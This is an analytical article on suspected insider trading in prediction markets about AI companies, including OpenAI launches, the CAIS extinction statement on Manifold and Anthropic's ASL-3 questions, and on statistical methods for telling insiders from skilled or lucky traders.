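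Other accounts drew suspicion over their bets on when Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash. In ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025), the monitoring service PolyBeats reported that several traders had made strikingly similar bets on a release between 16 and 31 December. Market prices implied a 1% chance of a release by 30 November, 9% by 15 December and 91% by 31 December. Google released Flash on 17 December.

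However, those prices already implied an 82% chance of the same window. A trader who bought No on the 15 December deadline and Yes on the 31 December deadline would have paid $1.82 to receive $2 if both bets won, a profit of only about 10%. Traders could have made these bets without a leak, just by agreeing with the market. The bets would be more suspicious if these accounts had bought first, at much better prices, and moved the market to that view. ChainCatcher assumes a leak in its headline, but prices from a single day cannot show whether these accounts bought before the market moved.

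### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

Much of the public suspicion about OpenAI comes from Unusual Whales, a financial data company. WIRED reported that Unusual Whales had identified 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The positions WIRED described were bets on when OpenAI would release the video generator Sora, the model GPT-5 and its web browser, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

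The 77 flagged positions were spread across 60 wallets, so at least 43 wallets had only one. Insiders may abandon an account after using it once. The pattern may also result from the method, because an analyst who treats new accounts as suspicious will find many accounts with little history. WIRED's report gives no combined stake or profit for the 77 positions.

Journalists have described two of these episodes in more detail. The Information, which looked at the trades displayed on the accounts, reported another involving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model.

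| Event | Bets placed before the news | Stake | Profit | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | Two or three days | Not reported | Over $16,000, one wallet | A good guess about a public dispute |
| Launch of OpenAI's browser, 2025 | Up to 40 hours | $309,486, 13 wallets | Not reported | Public hints or rumours |
| Release of GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | About a week or less | Not reported | Over $13,000, four accounts | Rumours, or luck among many traders |

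The published accounts do not give the entry price for any of the three, which is a serious gap because the price shows how much the trader disagreed with other traders. If the 13 browser wallets paid an average of 90 cents, they made about $34,000 by betting on what most traders already expected. At 30 cents, they would have made about $722,000 and would have had to know or guess something that most traders did not.

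#### Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Two days later, a new wallet placed what WIRED called a significant bet that he would return. The bet won when OpenAI announced his reinstatement, and the wallet never bet again. The bettor could have been someone close to the negotiations or someone who followed the news and believed that OpenAI's staff and investors would force the board to back down, and one successful bet is not enough evidence to tell which.

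Altman's return also differs from a product launch because, for much of the dispute, even the people involved may not have known how it would end. An insider would have had a better estimate of the outcome than the public, but would not have known a settled date in advance.

#### The browser launch

The browser bets are more suspicious because they involve a group of accounts. According to Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, 13 wallets with no trading history appeared in the 40 hours before the launch and put $309,486 on the correct outcome, or about $24,000 per wallet. That is a large first bet for someone new to the site. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* treats the launch as a major trigger for insider trading.

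The 13 wallets may not have belonged to 13 people. One person can open several, and an employee might do so to hide a large bet, or an outsider for privacy. If one person owned all the wallets, the cluster would be evidence of a single confident trader rather than of a secret spreading among many employees, which Saincome suggested might be happening.

New accounts might also appear together because a public hint suggested the launch was close, or because people copied the first large bets. An analyst could test those explanations with the time and price of each purchase and a timeline of what OpenAI and the press had made public. If the wallets bought before any hint appeared and while the price was still low, the innocent explanations would be much less plausible.

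#### GPT-5.2

In the week before GPT-5.2 came out, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released it on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Any release up to the deadline would have won, so the bettors did not need to know the exact day.

This is the weakest of the three episodes, with a profit of a little over $3,000 per account. Every popular contract has winners, and a journalist who looks for them afterwards will find them. A trader who followed rumours in the technology press could have made the same bet. The small profit does not rule out insider trading, however, since an employee might keep bets small to avoid attention.

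#### Accounts that keep winning

Repeated success is better evidence of insider trading than a single win. Peter Liu, a former Google DeepMind researcher, published results from Compound AI, an automated system that searches Polymarket's trading records. According to Dubach, the system found accounts that were "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", including at least one that traded only on OpenAI events.

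A record like that could belong to an employee, or to an enthusiast who studies every change to OpenAI's website and bets only on the company they know best. Dubach does not give the accounts' names, stakes or profits, or the number of launches they predicted correctly, so readers cannot judge how unusual the record was.

Compound AI also found AlphaRaccoon again after it changed its name, along with another account, yicici, that had made money on the same Google contracts. Dubach takes this as a sign of a coordinated network. But Polymarket's trades are public, and Dubach reports that programmers have built bots to copy suspected insiders, so yicici may have simply copied trades and had no contact with Google.

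### Safety decisions

None of these cases is known to concern a safeguard declaration or a safety delay. The suspected trades on AI developers reported by journalists concern product launches and Altman's job, and the charges against Spagnuolo concern search rankings. OpenAI has not said what the employee it dismissed bet on, so that case could be an exception, but no public evidence suggests it is.

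The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has made such trades, because a safety decision can determine the outcome of a market that doesn't mention safety. One Polymarket contract asked whether Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model by 22 June 2026. Under the rules on Struct, the model had to be available to the general public, and "any form of private access" would not count. If Anthropic had decided for safety reasons to offer the model only to selected organisations, No would have won. An employee who had bought No in advance would have looked like any other trader who doubted the model would launch by that date.

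There appears to be no public report of suspected insider trading on that contract or on Anthropic's other launches. Anthropic's staff may have been more careful, or analysts may have spent less time looking. Insiders could win only mana, Manifold's play money, on its ASL-3 and ASL-4 questions, which explicitly named a safety level.

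## The leaked extinction statement on Manifold

Some insiders have bet on an AI safety question with only mana at stake, and several later admitted it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By then Manifold users had been betting for ten days on whether such a statement would appear.

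*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* is the fullest history of the episode. A Manifold employee wrote it soon afterwards from trading records, chat messages and interviews. The evidence is better than for most suspected trades on Polymarket, because several traders explained what they knew and when they learned it.

### From 10% to 59%

On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement was in preparation, opened three contracts on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May contract opened at 50%, like every Manifold question at the time. Traders who had no reason to expect a major statement within days soon pushed it down to about 10%.

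Only Firstuserhere bet on Yes that first day. He worked in AI, but other users knew him mainly as a keen Manifold trader. His bets of around Ṁ300, which the Manifold employee valued at about $3, made the price jump visibly because the question was thinly traded. Other traders pushed the price back down each time. On 21 May Quinesweeper began buying Yes as well, and the orders grew larger.

A few commenters suspected insider trading, but others feared fraud. Quinesweeper had never written a question before and would resolve this one himself, so he could have bought Yes and then resolved it Yes regardless of what happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution, which protected people who bet on No from a dishonest resolver but not from better-informed traders.

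CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the question. He sold his Yes shares, and the price dipped. By then or soon after, the information was also spreading through another user, Hyperion, who had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date. Hyperion told two other users on 23 May, and all three bet heavily on Yes. Hyperion later said that the people betting against them had made the question so active that it reached Manifold's front page.

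Firstuserhere at first only suspected that a letter existed, and said publicly that he had no inside information. As the question became popular, he recognised former colleagues among the people buying Yes and asked them about it privately. They confirmed the statement and its planned date. He stopped commenting but kept buying, while other users continued to rely on his earlier denial.

### Why the price stayed near 50%

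Several traders now knew that the answer was very likely to be Yes. Firstuserhere told the Manifold employee that a few of them had agreed not to go above 55%. As long as the price stayed low, the group could keep buying cheaply from people who bet on No. Firstuserhere used large limit orders, which are standing offers to buy at a fixed price and can absorb many No bets without raising the market price.

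Hyperion's group also began pasting the same joke into the comments. Others copied it, and one of the insiders made memes about the question. Some users came to believe there was no statement and people were buying Yes only for fun. The Manifold employee could not determine whether the insiders were trying to keep their opponents betting or to protect CAIS from a leak.

A trader called Mira then became a market maker, placing orders on both sides, such as buying Yes at 40% and No at 60%. At those prices, a Yes share and a No share together cost Ṁ0.80 and pay Ṁ1 whatever happens. The price settled around 50%, so anyone looking at it would have thought nobody knew the answer, even though some traders had already read the statement.

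Shortly before publication the price was 59%, up from 10%. On a logarithmic scoring rule, that rise brought about three quarters of the improvement that a move from 10% to certainty would have. The insiders therefore made the forecast much better and gave up very little to do so. This is broadly consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, which argues that insider trading "should only increase accuracy". However, they also held the price below the probability they believed and joined in jokes that misled other traders, so the forecast improved by less than their knowledge allowed.

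### The forecaster who knew there were insiders

Jack, whom the Manifold employee called the site's top trader and forecaster, was 95% sure that somebody was using inside information. He still lost a sizeable amount of mana on the May contract.

Jack had tried to infer what Firstuserhere knew from the prices he was willing to pay. Firstuserhere was buying Yes at up to 90% on the June and July contracts, but until the last couple of days he went no higher than 30% or 40% on May. Jack concluded that a letter was coming but that its date was still uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of a letter at 90–95% by the later deadlines and 55% by the end of May. These figures imply a chance of about 60% that the letter, if it came by the later deadlines, would come within two days. That forecast was fairly bold but still too low, since the letter did come within those two days.

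Jack wrongly assumed that traders' bids showed what they believed. An insider who expects other people to keep betting on No, unlike one who trades only against a formula, has good reason to stop buying well before the price reaches their own estimate. Firstuserhere probably bid low at first because he did not know the date, and later because he wanted to buy at a low price. He was also dividing his mana among three contracts, which limited what he could spend on any one.

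Jack chose his stake with the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If the market gives Yes a probability *p* and the trader believes in a lower probability, *q*, the rule is to stake (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the trader's wealth on No. For example, at a market price of 65%, a trader who believed 55% would stake about 15%. Jack did not report the price at which he bought. The rule limits the damage from bad luck, but it can also lead a trader to bet a large share of their wealth on a mistaken estimate.

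Adverse selection made Jack's loss worse. He found it easy to buy No on the May contract, where insiders were eager to take the other side. He wanted more Yes shares in the June and July contracts, but hardly anyone was betting on No, so he could bet large amounts only against better-informed people. His June and July shares recovered part of the loss. He later opened a question on whether the prices had been rational and resolved it at 80%, because he thought the June and July contracts had been reasonably priced and the May contract too low.

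Mira confronted Firstuserhere in private, then stopped market making and bought more than Ṁ150,000 worth of Yes shares, which the Manifold employee valued at about $1,500.

The last important trade came from Katja Grace, who writes about AI and had signed the statement. She had heard a rumour that CAIS would publish it at 10:00 British time, 2 a.m. for her, and stayed up refreshing the page. At 10:06, as soon as she saw the statement, she placed her first bet and moved the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30. Grace revealed nothing before publication, although she knew when to watch because she had private information. She could still make a good profit partly because other insiders had kept the price down.

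The insiders had also taken a risk, because the May deadline was only a day after publication. A two-day delay would have lost them everything they had staked on that contract.

### The dispute over deletion

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisation wanted to make it easier to discuss severe risks from AI and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. This plan depended on many well-known names appearing together. When the betting began, CAIS was still collecting signatures and preparing its press announcement. Google had also mistakenly included the statement in its search results, so a curious trader could have found the text.

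Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the Manifold employee that the question had created "an unnecessary risk". If the statement had leaked early, CAIS might have had nothing ready for journalists. He compared this to rushing out a book, which would not leave readers better informed. He accepted that the market could better inform people about whether a letter was coming, but argued that it would have damaged public understanding overall.

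The damage Hendrycks feared does not seem to have occurred. The statement made headlines, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it publicly. Observers could infer from the price only that some prominent statement would probably appear soon, not what it would say or who had signed it. But Hendrycks was objecting to the risk of damage, which CAIS bore without gaining anything.

The early warning was also of little use to the public. The Manifold employee suggested that such a question might help if a low price prompted somebody to write a letter, or if the betting built anticipation for one. But the question's creator already knew that a statement was coming, and Manifold was too small for anticipation there to matter much. The employee thought it would have been more useful to ask whether the next statement would lead to discussion in the US government, because the answer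 could help organisers decide when to publish.

On 23 May Quinesweeper asked Manifold whether it could delete his questions at an organisation's request. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets "due to infosec reasons" (information security). It suggested hiding revealing comments, but warned that this might attract attention. Quinesweeper hid some comments, removed the May question from public listings and changed his username, which had been his real name. Users found this very strange and shared links to the question on Discord, a chat service.

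CAIS never contacted Manifold directly, and Manifold's staff learned which organisation was involved only after publication. The employee then called CAIS's request reasonable and apologised to CAIS on Manifold's behalf, but expected the site to keep refusing deletions, partly because a deletion would itself be conspicuous.

Manifold's moderators could handle a question more quietly by taking it off the public listings. In the discussion below the article, a moderator recalled that an employee of a large technology company had opened a question about the company, and the employee's boss wanted it removed. The moderator unlisted the question and told the employee to resolve it as void. In the CAIS case, however, the question was already popular by the time Quinesweeper unlisted it.

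Readers of the article disagreed about the trading. One thought it wrong for anyone who had accepted an embargo to bet or knowingly tip off someone who would. This reader thought people who had merely heard the secret from a friend might be free to trade, but should consider the effect on the friend's reputation. The reader also wanted Manifold never to delete a question because of its subject, since careful observers would learn something even from a quiet deletion. People with important secrets, the reader added, might do best to avoid prediction markets altogether, because someone who avoids only one question gives a hint about it.

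Another reader saw no problem, arguing that insider trading on an information market adds information. A lawyer replied to a similar argument that leaks make people share less the next time, and that learning of the statement a few days early was worth very little by comparison. The lawyer's argument is persuasive here because nobody appears to have used the early warning for anything except betting.

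### Other suspected cases on Manifold

After the statement came out, Hyperion wrote that "many AI markets on Manifold are heavily insider traded". Hyperion had just taken part in one such case and may have known of others, but gave no examples. There is much less public evidence for any other case.

The best evidence of insider trading on Manifold concerns an earlier event, the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee described meeting people at two social gatherings who claimed to be trading on inside information about the launch. One had bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when OpenAI allegedly postponed it. These traders used anonymous accounts, so the employee could not match them to particular bets and only suspected they had made some of the large Yes purchases that February.

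Public information could also explain those price movements. The first jump in February came when Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, which people correctly suspected was running on GPT-4. The price rose again after 9 March, when an executive at Microsoft Germany said publicly that the launch was imminent. The employee welcomed the insiders' contribution and said they would have earned more by placing a large standing order just above the current price than by buying suddenly. Firstuserhere used large standing orders two months later.

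Later examples mostly involve leaks rather than trades. On Manifold's *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info about OpenAI?*, commenters looked for secrets in the posts of Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. They dismissed most of the posts they examined as nonsense, and none of them accused Roon or anyone else of insider trading.

On a Manifold question about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, a commenter mentioned a retracted article about a silver-medal result by Google DeepMind and called it "possibly embargo-breaking". The company announced the result soon afterward. Anyone who found the article while it was online could have used it to bet, and no commenter identified a suspicious trade.

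Staff at the AI companies would have had a much more valuable secret in July 2025, when OpenAI's model reached a gold-medal score. An undated page from before the result shows Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* at 52%, with commenters arguing about published test scores. One forecaster recalled, without naming the market, that the odds of a gold medal fell from 50% to about 26% in the week before the news. If insiders were buying Yes in that market, they bought too little to stop the fall.

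## Telling insiders from skilled or lucky traders

Several people who bet on the extinction statement later explained what they knew. Polymarket traders rarely explain their bets, so analysts have to work from the trading record. They look for bets that were unusually large, well timed or successful. Skilled traders make such bets too, and with so many people trading, some will make them by luck.

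### What the public ledger records

Polymarket's ledger gives outsiders far more detail than a stock exchange does. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) contains all 1.2 billion trades made in 1.3 million markets on the first version of the exchange, from November 2022 to April 2026. Nechepurenko explains that anyone can see the wallets on both sides of a trade, its size, its time and which side bought. They can also look up when a wallet first appeared on the blockchain and where its money came from.

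*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, describes an account that placed its first trade 71 minutes before news broke of the February 2026 strike on Iran, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. The account made about $553,000. But each kind of evidence in the ledger also has innocent explanations.

| What the ledger shows | Why it may point to an insider | What else could explain it |
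|---|---|---|
| Age of the wallet | Someone opened it for a single bet | A new customer, or a trader who wants privacy |
| Source of the money | Several wallets share one source | A company that pools many customers' funds |
| Size of the bet | The trader staked far more than usual | A wealthy or reckless trader |
| Timing | The trader bought just before the news | A public clue |
| Record of wins | Unlikely bets keep winning | Skill, luck or copying |

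The ledger does not contain a trader's name, employer or reasons for betting. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit that investigates corruption, tried to trace money from suspicious wallets but often could get no further than a company holding funds for thousands of customers. Only an authority with the power to demand records could find out which customer had placed the bet. Analysts also cannot see what a trader did on other sites, so a bet that looks like a bold prediction may be insurance against a loss elsewhere.

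### Scoring unusual bets

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet's betting in each market separately, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the others. Their score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
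- how much profit it made
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader backed one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, including some around OpenAI's browser launch. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time. They estimate the abnormal profit at about $143 million, or roughly $680 per pair.

A permutation test checked whether luck could explain the win rate by reshuffling the data many times to find out what chance alone would produce. The actual rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the chance result, partly because the sample was so large. With this many independent bets, each with an even chance of winning, one standard deviation would be only about 0.1 percentage points, so a lead of 6.5 points would be enough to reach 60. The test is good evidence that these traders did better than chance, but it does not show why.

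The win rate also needs careful interpretation because profit is one of the five signals, so the score will tend to pick out winners whether or not they were insiders. The study covered nearly 50,000 wallets, and given the number of flagged combinations, wallets with any flagged bets had them in at least four markets on average. An insider could reach four by betting on several deadlines for one event, but a professional trader would do so more easily.

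Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million in profit they flagged "almost certainly a lower bound" because they counted only purchases and left out small positions. This would be right if most of that profit came from inside information, but if much of it came from skill or luck, the amount earned from inside information could be well below $143 million. They acknowledge that they cannot see traders' full portfolios or rule out coincidence.

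A longer record of success does not distinguish insiders from skilled traders either. Gómez-Cram and co-authors tested whether accounts did better than they would have by choosing sides at random. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* that a trader who is good at basketball bets would pass that test as easily as one with classified information. The test also excludes anyone who traded on fewer than ten events, so it would miss an employee who bets only once.

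To find such one-time bettors, the same researchers used a separate rule, which flagged 1,950 recently opened accounts that bet on a single event and then stopped betting. Three of them had bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The leading account's profit matched, to the dollar, the figure in the US indictment of a soldier over those bets. The rule can therefore find accounts that prosecutors consider criminal, but nobody has measured what share of the other flagged accounts belong to insiders.

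### Wallets that win long shots

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looks for people who keep winning bets at low market odds. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) defines a long shot as bets totalling at least $2,500, made from one wallet within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 long shots it covers, 14% won. The share was 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence matters.

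The military figure is remarkable because traders paid at most 35 cents, so even the most expensive of these bets should have won only about 35% of the time. Rates below 35% are harder to interpret, since a 25% win rate would be very high if the average price was 10 cents but low if it was 30 cents. Traders can also beat the odds because the public has misjudged something. According to the Collective, this is why long shots on Donald Trump did well in the 2024 US election.

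AI model launches presumably belong to the Collective's technology category. Only culture markets had a higher success rate than political ones, so long shots on technology won less than 25% of the time. This gives no sign of insider trading on the scale that the military figures suggest. But it is weak evidence about AI companies, because the category includes many other subjects and a few wallets could have been very successful while most lost. The Collective suspects that markets on what individual politicians say and do had this pattern of a few very successful wallets among many losing ones.

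Some of the Collective's findings about political markets may apply to AI companies. The Collective expects the most insider trading where a group decides on behalf of an institution, because more people know the plan than when someone makes a personal choice. A model launch is such a decision. In political markets that depended on group decisions, 18% of wallets won at least 90% of their long-shot bets, compared with 11% in markets that depended on the public, such as elections. If luck and ordinary skill produce an 11% rate in both kinds of market, they would explain 11 of every 18 wallets that did this well in the group-decision markets.

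Winning long-shot bets also clustered in the last hours before military markets closed, outnumbering losing ones in five of the final six two-hour periods. But a market on a strike may close early because the strike has happened, and some of the traders who won late may simply have seen the news before others.

In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective defined a narrower profile, which it calls an Orca: a wallet that bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its long shots. It classed 556 of the 12,355 wallets it examined as Orcas. The Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that 152 of these Orcas traded in military markets and won more than $8 million. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders and bots made small losses.

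A wallet has to win most of its long shots to count as an Orca, so high returns follow largely from the definition. More than half of Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which is better evidence because account age is not part of the definition.

Luck can produce some of these records. If 4,000 people each placed a single long shot and 14% of such bets won, about 560 of them would have a perfect record. At the same success rate, the chance of winning four out of five bets is about 1 in 600. That calculation assumes the bets were on separate events. Someone who bet on five deadlines for the same launch might win four of those bets with one good guess.

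Copying makes the records even harder to interpret. Before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, Orcas tended to bet first, and bots and high-volume traders followed. Some successful wallets, possibly including the yicici account, may therefore belong to people who only copied others.

### Measuring price moves before the news

Instead of looking for suspicious wallets, analysts can ask how much of the answer was already in the price when the public found out. Nechepurenko's ForesightFlow project measures this with the Information Leakage Score:

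score = (price at the time of the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

The final value is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Suppose a contract on a model launch opens at 20 cents, stands at 60 cents when the company announces the model, and resolves Yes. The score is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.5, so half of the total move came before the announcement. A score of 0 means the price had not moved by then, and a negative score means it had moved away from the final value.

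Nechepurenko sets conditions for using the score:

- The opening price should be between 10 and 90 cents. One contract opened at 94 cents, rose to 99.6 before the assumed time of the news and resolved Yes. Its score was 0.93, although the price had moved by less than six cents.
- The total move should be at least 5 cents. In practice this adds nothing, because any contract that opens between 10 and 90 cents moves by at least 10 cents when it resolves.
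- The score should not change much if the analyst chooses a slightly different time for the news.

The original version also requires a specific event that the public learned about at an identifiable time.

In a first trial, Nechepurenko did not know when the news broke and assumed it was 24 hours before each market resolved. The score was positive in 15.2% of 725 markets where insiders were plausible and in 21.4% of 683 comparison markets, many of them on sport, so the method failed to pick out the riskier group. The main reason was probably the assumed time. Political and regulatory news often broke more than a day before the market resolved, so the score counted price moves after the news as if they came before it.

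The score can mislead even when it uses the correct time for the news. One market asked whether a particular politician would be named in newly released files about Jeffrey Epstein. Nechepurenko established when the relevant photographs had come out and calculated a score of 0.57, which looks like a substantial leak. But a single wallet accounted for 92.6% of the Yes purchases before then, and it had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022, so its owner looked like a professional trader rather than an insider. Two days after the release, the price fell from 53 to 22 cents and then recovered, apparently because traders disagreed about whether a photograph counted under the rules. Bets on AI companies often depend on wording in the same way, so a sudden price move may reflect a new reading of the contract rather than a leak.

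#### Deadline contracts

Nechepurenko then checked the method against 24 markets from eight publicly known episodes of suspected insider trading. None met all the conditions, and 21 of them (87.5%) failed partly because they were not the type of market the score was designed for. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes 87.5% as the share of documented cases on deadline contracts. This is too definite, because the 21 also include markets that the software could not classify or had no classification for. Many of the 21 were deadline contracts, but the exact share is uncertain.

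Deadline contracts need a different calculation because their prices should fall while nothing happens. A 30-day contract on a model launch might open at 50 cents, with an equal chance of a launch on each remaining day. After 20 days without a launch, the price should have dropped to about 21 cents. If employees then bought until it was back at 50 cents and the launch came the next day, the original score would be zero, even though their buying had more than doubled the price. Nechepurenko's adjusted version compares the last price before the event with the 21 cents that a well-informed outsider would have expected, which gives a score of about 0.59.

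The adjustment depends on a good estimate of how such chances change over time, and few markets have suitable data. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets on military, regulatory and corporate events and could calculate a score for 88 of them. The score held up for only 12 of those 88 when the assumed time of the event changed. Of 32 markets from documented cases, only a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds had a score. That score was 0.012, which indicates almost no leakage, and it did not hold up when the assumed time changed.

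Many events have no clear starting point. Nechepurenko had AI models search for the date of each event, then repeated the search on a sample with a different model. The two dates matched in 26 of 45 cases. For military and corporate events, they matched in 15 of 19. This is encouraging for AI launches, which companies usually announce at a definite time. However, a high score would not show who had moved the price or how they knew.

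### Public clues and innocent winners

An outsider can learn a great deal about an AI company's plans without receiving any confidential information. Some common clues are:

- the name of an unreleased model in public code, documentation or a list of available models
- a strong anonymous model on a test leaderboard (Chatbot Arena users tried a version of GPT-4o under another name days before OpenAI announced it in May 2024)
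- a notice that the company will soon retire an older model
- an invitation to a launch event, or a hint from an executive
- a page that the company publishes too early, as Google did with its 2025 search rankings

Traders who watch for these clues can look very much like insiders, and the clues can also make the leakage score misleading. Suppose the contract that rose from 20 to 60 cents before the announcement did so because someone had found the model's name in public code. An analyst who missed the discovery would treat the official announcement as the news, get a score of 0.5, and wrongly report a leak. If the discovery counts as the news, the score is 0, because the price was still 20 cents when the discovery became public.

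The same problem came up in the US elections of November 2026. The New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had placed them before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, which raised the possibility of early access to the poll results. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found many other large, risky trades in the trader's history. By matching blockchain deposits to Kalshi bets, Abrams also found that the trader might have staked $153,000 on Nebraska ten minutes after the poll came out. The trader had bet on Michigan while the pollsters were still conducting interviews. Two experts reviewed the findings and told Abrams that the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

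The trader also kept the bets until Election Day, although someone who knew only the polls in advance could have sold at a profit once they were published. Abrams reasonably counts this against the theory, but the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's study of the 2025 strike on Iran treats holding a winning bet to the end as a warning sign. Both can be right, because someone who knows that a strike is coming has no reason to sell early, while someone who has seen a poll still does not know who will win and so has a reason to sell. An analyst therefore has to decide what the supposed secret was before judging whether the trader behaved like someone who knew it.

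Big profits are not a reliable sign of insider trading either. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

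This finding is a reason not to treat a list of the most profitable accounts as a list of suspects. It is consistent with the evidence of insider trading elsewhere on the site, because an employee who makes $16,000 from one launch will not be among the largest winners and would hardly affect a study of them. Specialists, such as people who follow one AI company closely, may also do well in small markets without inside information. *Polymarket-v1 Database* reports that prices were more accurate in markets with wider spreads, and attributes this to informed specialists who trade in niche subjects.

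### How many flagged traders are insiders?

Even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people if insiders are rare enough. As a made-up example, suppose analysts examine 10,000 positions, 1% of which belong to insiders, and their test flags 80% of the insiders' positions and 3% of the rest. It would flag 80 positions held by insiders and 297 held by other traders.

| | Positions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
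| Insiders | 100 | 80 |
| Others | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 377 |

Only 80 of the 377 flagged positions, or 21%, belong to insiders, so an analyst who accused all 377 traders would be wrong about nearly four out of five. The test is still useful because the chance that a position is an insider's rises from 1% among all positions to 21% among flagged ones.

The result depends heavily on how common insiders are. If they held 0.1% of positions, under 3% of the flagged positions would be theirs, and if they held 5%, the share would be 58%. A winning bet on a launch date that hundreds of employees knew therefore deserves more suspicion than the same bet on next week's Bitcoin price. Reducing false alarms also helps a great deal. If the test flagged 1% of innocent positions instead of 3%, insiders would make up 45% of the flagged group.

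A second warning sign adds less evidence when it often accompanies the first, even among innocent traders. For example, a new wallet may have bet on only one event because it has had little time to bet on others. Analysts should therefore not count a wallet's newness and its focus on one event as independent evidence of insider trading.

Nobody knows the error rates of the tests that analysts use to identify insiders on Polymarket. To measure them, researchers would need many bets for which they already knew whether the trader was an insider. Nechepurenko estimates that the public record contains only 10 to 30 high-confidence cases over two years. If a test caught 16 of 20 known insiders, the share of all insiders it would catch could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Even that range may be too optimistic, because the known cases were discovered partly because they were conspicuous.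 The 77 positions on OpenAI that Unusual Whales flagged may therefore include many insiders or very few.

Checking who traders are separates insiders from other traders much better than checking for another trading pattern. In the invented example, suppose that all 80 insiders worked for the company, along with 1% of the 297 innocent traders. Checking employment would leave about 83 people, 96% of them insiders. Kalshi can do some of this because it knows who its customers are. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Kalshi has introduced employment checks for selected markets. An employer can also check which files an employee had opened. Neither check would easily find an employee's friend who bet on a tip.

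## How a company's own words and timing settle a market

A company can decide the outcome of a bet about itself even if none of its employees bet or think about prediction markets. Anthropic's choices of wording, names and access decided bets in 2025 on ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, and in 2026 on the release of its model Claude Mythos.

### "Without hedging"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. It explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required them. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for them with every earlier model but could not do so with Claude Opus 4, so it called the step "precautionary and provisional".

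Anthropic's policy also requires stronger safeguards if the company has not determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic could therefore apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 indefinitely without ever saying that it was an ASL-3 model.

This complicated Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, on which 36 people had bet. Like the ASL-4 question, it could resolve Yes only if Anthropic asserted the level "without hedging" by the end of 2025. The question's creator, a user called cash, quoted Anthropic's sentence about activating the ASL-3 standards and planned to resolve Yes the next morning unless someone objected.

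The user theincredibleholk objected, pointing out that Anthropic had specifically avoided claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3. The creator agreed that this looked like significant hedging, which the question's description ruled out, and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination about the model.

Waiting was the better reading of the terms, but it made the outcome depend even more on Anthropic. The company had already applied the safeguards that a positive finding would require, so it had little practical need to finish the assessment by any particular date. If it said nothing more, the question would resolve No on 1 January 2026 under its written terms, although Anthropic had treated the model as ASL-3 since May. The question was still open at 89% after the exchange, so traders probably expected either a firmer statement or a lenient resolver. It is unclear how the question resolved.

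### Other questions about the same announcement

At least three other Manifold questions depended on how their creators read the same announcement.

| What traders bet on | Evidence required | Effect of the May 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system | An assertion without hedging | Creator planned to resolve Yes, then waited |
| Whether a released model would be "dangerously ASL-3" | The creator's best judgment | Resolved Yes on 23 May |
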